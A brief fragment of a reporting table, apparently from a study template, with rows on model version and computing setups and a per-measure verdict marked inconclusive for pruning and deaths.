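| Model and computing setup | Model version, software, hardware and numerical precision, with the range of results across setups | One version, two setups; gap of 2 points in both |
| Verdict | Equivalent, different or inconclusive, separately for each measure | Inconclusive for pruning and for deaths |
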